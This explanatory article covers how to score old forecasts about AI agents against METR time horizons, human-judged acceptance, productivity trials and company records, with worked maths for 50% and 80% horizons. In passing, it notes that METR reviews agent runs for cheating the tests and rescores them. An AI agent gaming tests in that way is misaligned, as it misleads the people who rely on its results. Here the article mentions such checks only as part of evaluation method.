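# Scoring forecasts about AI agents: benchmark time horizons versus field evidence

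## What it means to score a forecast about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a file editor, that let it work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Years before agents worked well, people were forecasting when they would do work that takes a person a few minutes, an hour, or a day. Some of those dates have now passed. Scoring such a forecast means comparing its date with the date when agents first did that work. Most of the difficulty is in determining when, or whether, that happened.

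In an invented example, someone writes in 2022 that AI agents will do one-hour software tasks by the end of 2025, and three people check the forecast afterwards.

One way to score the forecast is against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released early that year, had roughly even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Tests written in advance determined whether a task was complete. By this measure, the capability arrived most of a year before the deadline, so the forecast was too late.

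Another scorer has run a software project and asks whether she would accept the agent's code into it. METR's reviewers asked much the same question about the same model's work, and found none of the changes they read acceptable as written. By her standard, then, the capability was still missing in mid-2025, and if it arrived in, say, mid-2026, the forecast was too early.

The last person trusts the tests but doesn't think an agent can do a task if it succeeds only half the time, and requires four successes in five. Agents reach that rate only on shorter tasks, so by this standard they meet the forecast some months later. That may still be close enough to December 2025 for the forecast to count as correct.

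All three have read the same sentence, and none has made a mistake. They have used different yardsticks, meaning different kinds of evidence for judging whether a forecast came true. The problem is more than a shortage of good tests. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis: nobody has a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature, and every existing measure tracks something related to capability, not capability itself. A dated forecast avoids part of this problem because it needs only a threshold and a date, not an evenly spaced scale. But people still need to agree on the threshold.

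Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which says it studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Nearly all its money comes from donations, and it takes none from AI companies, though it uses their models for free.

### Too early and too late

The crossing date is the date on which a yardstick first shows the forecast capability. The error of a forecast is then a subtraction:

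error = crossing date − forecast date

A positive error means that the forecast was too early, because its author expected the capability sooner than it came. A negative error means that the forecast was too late. "Early" and "late" describe the forecast, not the agents, and are easy to get backwards because a forecast is too late when agents reach the capability early. If the crossing date for the invented forecast is February 2025, the error is about minus ten months. If the crossing date is June 2026, the error is plus six months.

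Some forecasts have no crossing date yet. If the forecast date has passed and the yardstick still does not show the capability, the forecast was too early by at least the time elapsed since that date. If the capability appears before the forecast date, the forecast was too late, and it can be scored as such without waiting for that date. A crossing date also depends on someone having measured the models. METR typically takes at least a week or two to measure one model and skips some releases, according to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

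Forecasters do score themselves this way, but on one measure at a time, usually METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the guess much too conservative. Cotra made that judgment before the horizon had reached 24 hours. It was also specific to METR's tasks, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, warned that those tasks could barely distinguish the strongest models any more.

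### Four kinds of evidence

The most widely used evidence is success on curated tasks with automatic grading, where a task counts as done if the output passes prewritten tests. Researchers assemble the tasks, which in METR's case are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the agent works on them without help. METR runs each agent six times on every task, and people then review suspicious runs to see whether the agent cheated the tests. Skilled contractors make timed attempts at most of the same tasks, which gives the human baseline, the time that skilled people need. Because successive models attempt the same tasks, a crossing date is easiest to find with this kind of evidence, but it leaves out any task that a program can't grade. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they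 began by acknowledging that the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear.

The length in a time horizon is how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can be a bad sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a task that needs twenty operations but takes eighty because the agent keeps failing and retrying.

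A second kind of evidence uses the same sort of work, but a person judges the agent's output instead of a test program. The strict form is acceptance grading, which counts a task as done only if a person responsible for the work would use the output. METR's 2025 reviewers came close to this. They had an agent attempt real requests from two public software projects and judged whether each project could adopt the results without substantial extra work. The code had to work, come with adequate tests and documentation, be tidily formatted, and have no other faults that would make it hard to maintain. However, the reviewers were METR researchers standing in for the projects' maintainers, who might be stricter or more forgiving. This evidence is slow to gather and the samples are small, but it can cover work for which nobody knows how to write a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving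 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, included one such task, the design of new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the agents' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Randomized trials of assisted workers measure uplift, the change in a person's speed or output when they are allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was run for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed real jobs on projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers reported their own hours, and most recorded their screens. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Developers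 did not have to use AI on those jobs, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use it rather than the performance of an agent alone.

A trial like this cannot settle the invented forecast on its own. It might show no gain even if agents finish every one-hour task unaided, because people could spend the saved hour checking the work. It might also show a large gain from agents that never finish a task alone. Trials have also become harder to run as agents improve. When METR ran another trial from August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This is a selection effect, meaning that the people or tasks measured are not a fair sample of those the claim is about. METR (2026) concluded that its new figures were a poor guide to the true effect.

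Company records of delegated work come from the firms that build agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is the fullest example. OpenAI went through the logs of its own research staff, used an AI classifier to judge whether each session succeeded, sorted the tasks by the time a person would probably have needed, and counted how often someone had to step in. Staff chose what to hand over, how to phrase it and when to intervene, so the records reflect an organisation's choices as much as an agent's ability. This makes changes in the success rate hard to interpret, because it can rise when agents improve or when staff learn what not to ask, and it can fall when staff try harder tasks. The company is also reporting on its own product. A sequel in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, covered similar ground. The press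 picked up its finding that agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the company figures with the horizons that some forecasters project from benchmarks. He calculates that the projected horizons, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as what OpenAI sees internally, and concludes that we should trust the real-world data over the projections. He may be right about everyday research work. But the projections and the company figures differ in their tasks and in who decides what counts as success. These differences must explain part of the gap, so the ratio does not isolate how much worse agents perform outside the benchmark.

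### Capability, reliability and usefulness

Much of the disagreement arises because people call an agent "able" to do a task without distinguishing capability, reliability and usefulness. Capability is whether the agent can do the task on at least one attempt. Reliability is how often it succeeds. Usefulness is whether the person who needed the work ends up better off after explaining the task, checking the result and fixing it.

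An agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks in a single test suite. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overall success rate near 50% can therefore include both tasks the agent reliably completes and tasks it always fails, and a user who can tell them apart in advance gets far more out of the agent than the average suggests. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also draws attention to how much shorter the time horizon is when the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%.

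Whether an agent saves a developer time depends on how reliable it is and on how long the developer would take to do the job by hand. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer needs 5 minutes to explain a job to an agent and 15 to check the result, and does the whole job by hand whenever the agent fails. If the job takes T minutes by hand and the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time with the agent is 20 + (1 − p)T, which is less than T only if p is greater than 20/T. For a newcomer who would need an hour, the agent saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in three. For a maintainer who knows the project and would finish the same job in 25 minutes, the same agent has to succeed more than four times in five.

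This matters for the invented forecast because METR's hours measure how long a newcomer takes. Its contractors start each task with little background, and METR says its human times probably overstate what a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job.

Joel Becker, who worked on both the time horizons and the developer trial, has suggested that reliability may need to reach 95 to 99% before developers can accept an agent's work quickly, without much checking. That would remove most of the 15 minutes in the sum above. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) offers this threshold as a possible explanation of the slowdown, but the trial did not measure it. He also describes a problem that success rates do not capture. If an agent can do only the first part of a job, the person doing the second part may need to know exactly how the first was done. Working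 that out can take so long that doing both parts by hand is quicker.

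## Restating an old forecast so that evidence can settle it

People who forecast what AI agents would do rarely gave a success rate, and most didn't say who would judge the work or what sort of person the agent had to match. A scorer has to fill in whatever is missing, preferably before looking up any results, because someone who already knows the benchmark numbers can usually find one reading that makes a forecast look right and another that makes it look wrong.

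The exact wording comes first, with the date on which the forecaster wrote it, because later summaries drift, including the forecaster's own. The scorer then has to fix:

- the length of the task, in a person's time and not the agent's
- the domain, including whether the claim covers some tasks of that kind, most of them or nearly all
- the success rate
- the judge, who could be a test program, an outside expert or the person who needs the work
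- the comparison person, who could be a newcomer, a typical professional or the best in the field
- whether a human may help along the way

Some details missing from a forecast can be found in the comments under the original post, where forecasters often answer questions. For the rest, the scorer has to choose a value and record it. If the verdict seems likely to depend on that choice, it is better to score the forecast under each plausible reading.

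Forecasts usually leave out much of what is needed to score them, as three examples show. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) lists things that neural networks would probably do by the end of 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers when various tasks would become feasible. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026. The table takes one claim from each.

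| | Ten-minute computer tasks, by end of 2025 | Payment website, by 2028 | AI assistants, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | ten minutes for a typical white-collar worker | missing | missing |
| Domain | "any computer task" | one kind of website | "various serious economic tasks" |
| Success rate | missing | missing | missing |
| Judge | missing | missing | missing |
| Comparison person | "any human" | missing | missing |
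| Human help | missing | none after the specification | missing |

### Ten-minute tasks and whole apps

Ngo based his predictions on the idea of a t-AGI, a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) By his examples, a one-minute AGI has to beat experts at looking up facts and blurring an image in Photoshop, a one-hour AGI at most white-collar tasks, and a one-day AGI at work such as developing new apps. The time limit applies only to the human. When a commenter objected, Ngo answered that the point was to compare an AI with unlimited time and a person with a fixed amount. METR's time horizon, which came two years later, works the same way.

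Ngo gave more than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would "beat any human on any computer task" that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Read literally, the forecast fails if one office worker does one such task better than the best AI, which he can hardly have meant. He explained a neighbouring prediction, about writing plans, as a claim that AI would do better than any one person across a wide range of fields, without having to beat the best specialist in each. Applying the same explanation to computer tasks, a scorer could test whether the agent's average result on a broad sample of ten-minute office tasks is better than any one worker's.

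On that reading, the choice of judge matters a great deal, because a pass/fail test program cannot rank two good spreadsheets. A METR horizon of ten minutes would support only the weaker claim that agents can complete ten-minute tasks, mostly in software.

Commenters also pressed Ngo on who the experts were. One pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some string theory questions in a second that are far beyond any current AI, because of intuitions he has built up over many years. The commenter suggested comparing AI with someone who starts out knowing only what is widely available online. Ngo thought it unfair to build a test from questions that one expert happens to have been studying. The same problem comes up with software, where METR counts the hours a task would take a newcomer to the codebase rather than a maintainer.

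Ngo predicted that AI would "autonomously design, code and distribute whole apps", except the most complex ones. "Autonomously" rules out human help, but the length of the task is unclear. Ngo's examples put app development among one-day tasks, although in 2023 he thought AI was a couple of years from one-hour AGI. These views are consistent if he expected apps to come sooner than other day-long work, or if he had small apps in mind. A scorer has to pick a size of app and decide whether "distribute" means getting it into a store where strangers can download it.

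The forecast's deadline depends on whose standard the scorer applies. Ngo wrote that his actual predictions were mostly closer to two years, and that he had allowed 2.75 because other people would apply different standards. His own date was therefore around spring 2025. A scorer with a demanding standard should use the end of 2025, while one who could somehow recover Ngo's own standard might fairly use spring 2025.

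Ngo's list has ten predictions, and one commenter took "more than 50%" to apply to each separately, which is the natural reading. If each had a 55% chance of coming true, Ngo should have expected four or five to fail, so one failure is weak evidence against his judgment.

In the comments, Ngo also offered a growth rate, which he called very haphazard. He suggested that t would increase tenfold every year and a half, which means doubling about every five and a half months. Growth rates are easier to check than levels, because two measures can start at different levels and still grow at the same rate. The check assumes, though, that agents improve at software tasks about as fast as at cognitive work in general.

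### A website that a lab could have built

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the expert survey stayed open until 24 October 2023 and that 15% of the researchers with working email addresses responded. Each respondent got four of the 39 tasks, so each task has about 250 estimates. In the payment-site task, an AI receives a set of specifications and builds a website that can process payments, including "secure payment integration", without further human input. In the fine-tuning task, it gets a one-sentence description, downloads an open-source language model and trains it further to improve its performance on a predetermined benchmark. The pooled forecast gave each of these two tasks at least a 50% chance by 2028.

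The researchers surveyed were estimating when a task would become feasible, so the 2028 forecast is about feasibility. The survey counts a task as feasible once a top lab would need under a year to get an AI to do it, whether or not any lab wants to try. Grace and colleagues left this condition out of the abstract of their preprint, which refers to AI systems "achieving" the milestones by 2028. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025, and its abstract uses "feasible".

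The difference can move a crossing date by up to a year. Suppose a lab first shows an agent building such a site in November 2025, after eight months' work. The task was then feasible by March 2025, and perhaps earlier. A public demonstration shows only the latest date the milestone could have become feasible. If no demonstration appears, a lab may still have been able to do it but had other priorities. So it is much easier to show that such a forecast was too late than too early.

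The year 2028 is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the survey asked its questions and how the answers were combined. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead. People in that half typically said nothing about any year before 2033, so their contribution to a 2028 forecast comes from the gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers before averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. The form of the question also has a large effect. For machines that outperform people at every task, the group that named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and the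 group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate.

A scorer who fills in the missing details might restate the forecast to say that there is at least a 50% chance that, by the end of 2028, one of the best-resourced labs could within a year have an agent that, given only a written specification, builds a payment site that a professional developer would be willing to put live four times in five. The scorer added the developer's judgment and the four-in-five threshold, which the survey respondents didn't agree to. To use time horizons as evidence, the scorer also has to estimate how long a person would need to build the site, which could be an afternoon or several weeks, depending on the specification. The fine-tuning task needs fewer additions because a benchmark already measures success, but its wording sets no minimum improvement,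 so a tiny gain would count.

### A scenario and its grades

Kokotajlo's text is looser still, because he was telling a story. He wrote a plausible 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a 2023 to follow it, and continued this way to 2026. When he posted the story on 6 August 2021, he expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed him about how it had turned out, and he said he had never been confident that everything in it would happen.

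Agents appear in the story as "bureaucracies", systems that combine many calls to language models. In the 2024 chapter, people can easily get a bureaucracy to do something impressive, but for most tasks they can't yet get it to "do OK all the time". This distinction between what an agent can sometimes do and what it does reliably is useful for scoring. In 2025, developers let models run longer inside bureaucracies before they answer, and AI learns to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026 "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". Assistants "finally work for various serious economic tasks", and companies sell lucrative services based on them. Everything that people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, is now happening successfully. A scorer can take the forecast's domain from the examples of those dreams in the 2022 chapter, such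 as an assistant that shops around for a USB stick and buys it, or one that builds a professor's personal website.

Kokotajlo remembers the forecast slightly differently from what he wrote. He told Collier that he had predicted good agents for 2025, able to use computers, browse the web and run for long periods. The recollection has some basis, because the 2025 chapter describes systems that learn to act "in a sort of agentic way". But assistants that work for serious tasks don't appear until 2026. A scorer who relied on the interview would put the predicted date a year too early and add twelve months to the error.

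*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), which covers the chapters for 2022 to 2024, skips most of this restating. The grader recorded anything that could reasonably pass for a meaningful prediction and scored it for correctness and difficulty. Correctness is 0 for an unambiguously wrong prediction, 1 for an ambiguous case or near miss, and 2 for an unambiguously right one. Difficulty runs from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient prediction with no trend to go on. The product of the two scores is called "smartness". The scheme comes from an Arb report on futurists' predictions.

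Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, and 19 of his 35 predictions were totally correct. The published totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong predictions are mistakes, because the rows for the separate years add up to 9 and 7. In the Arb report, Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 and 2.50, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison favors Kokotajlo.

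Grading difficulty is a good idea, because a forecaster who sticks to the obvious can be right about everything. But multiplying correctness by difficulty has odd effects. A near miss on a prediction of difficulty 4 earns four points, twice as many as a clear hit on something everyone knew. A wrong prediction earns zero whatever its difficulty, so a wild prediction that fails scores the same as a cautious one that fails.

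The grader also has a lot of discretion. For example, the grader counted "The hype is building" as a prediction for 2022. Splitting a sentence into two predictions, or merging two into one, changes the averages. To mark difficulty, the grader has to reconstruct what experts expected in 2021, which hindsight makes harder. The grading took roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional search. Several correctness marks changed after the forecaster Eli Lifland had seen them. When the grader had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, repeat the exercise on the earlier chapters, its correctness marks differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average, on a scale that goes up to 2. The model had no web search, so two careful people would probably agree more closely.

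The scheme also fails to record whether a forecast's date was too early or too late. Kokotajlo predicted the battle over chips between the United States and China for 2024, but Collier notes that it came in 2022. A grader could call that a near miss, but the mark would be the same if the battle had come in 2026.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The verb in the restated forecast usually determines which evidence should be used to score it. A claim about what agents can do should be tested on agents working alone, whether a program or a person judges the output. A claim that people are getting work done with AI, or doing it faster, should be tested with field evidence, such as randomized trials and company records. A trial's result also depends on things that aren't part of a forecast about ability, such as the time people spend checking the agent's work, and a benchmark score doesn't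 measure whether anyone uses the agent.

Ngo's predictions about computer tasks and apps are claims about ability, so the slowdown in METR's 2025 developer trial does not count against them. The survey's "feasible" also refers to ability, including that of systems nobody has built yet, but respondents may not always have answered in those terms. The pooled 50% date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable, although the two events sound nearly identical. Grace and colleagues considered several explanations, including that people took the occupations question to be about adoption despite an explicit instruction to think about feasibility.

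One sentence in Kokotajlo's 2026 chapter makes both kinds of claim. The claim that assistants "work" for serious economic tasks is about the agents, while the claim that they provide lucrative services means that people pay for them and get what they wanted. The rule splits the sentence into these two parts. To test the first, a scorer could have agents make a set of online purchases and build small websites without help, then have the people who asked for the work judge the results. To test the second, the scorer needs sales figures or records of use. Each part gets its own crossing date, and the whole sentence comes true on the later one.

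Customers may be happy with work that succeeded only because they kept stepping in, so records of use support the claim about ability only if they count unaided successes separately, as OpenAI's do. Economic growth is the wrong test of the second part, because in Kokotajlo's 2026 the stock market goes crazy over AI products but world GDP growth has not yet accelerated.

Keeping the two kinds of claim apart matters most when people agree about one and disagree about the other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close:

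| Benchmark | Score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

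They did much worse on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The question may have contributed to the miss by using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI as its starting point. Epoch AI also considered whether forecasters had confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, but found little sign of it in the reasons they gave. Another question could not be scored after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it rates. This can happen to even a carefully worded forecast if it depends on a measure that someone else controls.

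Epoch AI compares Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, to show what benchmark results leave unsettled. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they treat benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards AI that can do every job. If both expect a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench and the score comes in at 1.13, neither has learned much about who is right. RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs in parallel, so someone with Erdil's view can accept the score and still doubt that agents could do the research.

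Some disagreements are different. In the survey, people who expected the all-purpose machines before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the exception, since it grew faster than a group of unusually bullish forecasters expected. But revenue includes chatbot subscriptions as well as agents, so it can't alone settle a forecast about work people delegate to agents.

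## Reading a time horizon at 50 and at 80 percent reliability

METR's time horizons are an obvious check on a forecast that states a task length and a success rate, because METR publishes them in the same form. But each horizon is a point on a fitted curve, and some parts of that curve rest on much more evidence than others.

### From agent runs to a curve

METR draws its tasks from three collections. RE-Bench contains machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. HCAST contains self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that take a person from one minute to 30 hours. SWAA contains 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR added to measure models from before 2023.

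Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks that take a person different lengths of time. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

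METR takes the geometric mean of its contractors' successful times as the task's length. If two people took one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25%, according to a note written for METR. METR excludes failed attempts because contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28 to 47% longer, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. How human time is measured therefore matters more to a forecast about a level ("one-hour tasks by 2025") than to one about a growth rate.

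METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes failures caused by the setup. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a score, METR sets a pass mark. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. METR uses language models and keyword searches to help pick out runs for people to review for cheating, and rescores runs where necessary. It also checks whether the agent was allowed enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

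Each task now has a human time and a success rate. METR fits a logistic curve through these points, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h50 − ln t)))

P(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The fit estimates two numbers, h50 and b. The 50% horizon, h50, is the task length at which P(t) is one half, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 to 20 minutes is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 hours. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates the result.

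### GPT-5 at 50, 80 and 99 percent

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p. Setting P(t) equal to p and rearranging gives

1/p − 1 = exp(−b(ln h50 − ln t))

The logarithm of the left side is −logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds of success. So logit(p) = b(ln h50 − ln t), and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

h_p = h50 · exp(−logit(p)/b)

At 50% reliability, the odds of success are even, so logit(p) is zero and the formula returns h50. At 80%, the odds are four to one, so logit(p) is ln 4, or about 1.39.

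METR's first figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers fix the slope:

b = 1.39 / ln(137/25) = 1.39 / 1.70 ≈ 0.8

With this slope, the odds of success fall by a little over 40% each time the task length doubles. The curve gives GPT-5 about a 66% chance on a one-hour task and about 27% on an eight-hour one. Read the other way, from success rate to length, it gives:

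| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | just under 4 minutes |
| 99% | about half a minute |

If Joel Becker is right that developers need 95 to 99% reliability before they can accept an agent's work without much checking, the last two rows suggest that GPT-5 was reliable enough only on trivial jobs. But METR fits the curve mostly to results on tasks with success rates far from that range, and the 99% horizon is very sensitive to the slope, b. If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes but b is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the 80% horizon drops from 29 minutes to 19, and the 99% horizon drops from 50 seconds to 12.

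METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. According to the METR note, each band of task lengths would need around 300 highly diverse tasks, more than the whole current suite of 228. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

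The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail tasks that should be easy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) therefore tries a version of the curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, a figure loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. With that cap, the curve has no 99.9% horizon.

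### What half the time means

A 50% horizon of two hours might mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, which is closer to the first reading. If each run had been a coin flip, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than about two thirds.

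Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data for 26 models to check how consistent a model's results are across repeated runs of the same task. If the fitted curve were right and the runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task should have had the same result about 60% of the time. This expected share is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual share was 83%, so an agent's failures are much more predictable from one attempt to the next than a success rate suggests.

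This changes how much retrying helps. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks where its results are mixed. With one attempt at each task, it completes 50% of all tasks. With three attempts at each, it completes the third it always gets right and seven eighths of the mixed third, or 62.5% overall. If every task were an independent coin flip, three attempts would complete 87.5%. On these numbers, retrying can't raise the total above two thirds, because the agent can't do the remaining tasks.

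The same is probably true at the 80% horizon, where many of the failures are likely on tasks that the model fails every time. So when GPT-5 fails a 25-minute task, a second attempt probably has less than an 80% chance of succeeding.

### Turning the gap into months

The distance between the two horizons can be expressed as waiting time. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and 5.5 is roughly two and a half doublings. If the ratio stays constant while both horizons grow, the 80% horizon reaches any given length two and a half doubling times after the 50% horizon does:

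lag = doubling time × log2(h50/h80)

The lag is about 17 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and about nine months if it doubles every 3.6 months. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, which is how *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the recent pace, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024.

The invented forecast was that agents would handle one-hour software tasks by the end of 2025. The 50% horizon reached an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If the 80% horizon lags by 17 months, it reaches an hour in July 2026, and the forecast is seven months too early. If the lag is nine months, it reaches an hour in November 2025, and the forecast is slightly too late. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the lag for hour-long tasks was at most a year, as the faster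 growth rate implied.

The calculation assumes that the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, which looked safe for a long time. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, and that the 80% horizon was consistently four to six times shorter. GPT-5 fitted the pattern well, raising both records by about a quarter. The previous records were 1 hour 50 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

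### When the 50% horizon jumped alone

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, broke the pattern. METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was barely longer than GPT-5's. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a LessWrong discussion of the result, includes the view that METR's 80% figure was slightly too low and that 29 minutes was a better guess. Even 29 minutes is only 16% longer than GPT-5's 80% horizon, and it would make Opus 4.5's 50% horizon about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5.

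One participant argued that the 50% figure was out of line with Opus 4.5's other results. The participant used the rate at which Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models had been improving to estimate when the larger Opus models should have reached their reported scores. Opus 4.5 was about a week behind that schedule on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software issues, and 1.3 months ahead on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Only METR's 50% horizon was far off, and by this method it should have been between 190 and 210 minutes. This is a rough check because it assumes that the two model lines improve at the same speed, but it suggests that the jump was partly due to which long tasks happened to be in METR's suite.

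After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the ratio for Opus 4.5 fell to 7.6, but the ratio for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about ten. The table gives METR's published pairs, followed by two alternative analyses of Claude Opus 4.6. The last column converts each ratio into a lag, assuming a doubling time of 4.3 months.

| Model and analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Lag |
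|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first suite | 56 min | about 15 min | 3.7 | 8 months |
| GPT-5, first suite | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 320 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger suite | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5.2 | 10 months |
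| Claude Opus 4.6, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 11 months |

The first four rows look like a trend. Agents might be getting better at long, hard tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, or the method might exaggerate the gap for the strongest models. The evidence for the second explanation is fairly good.

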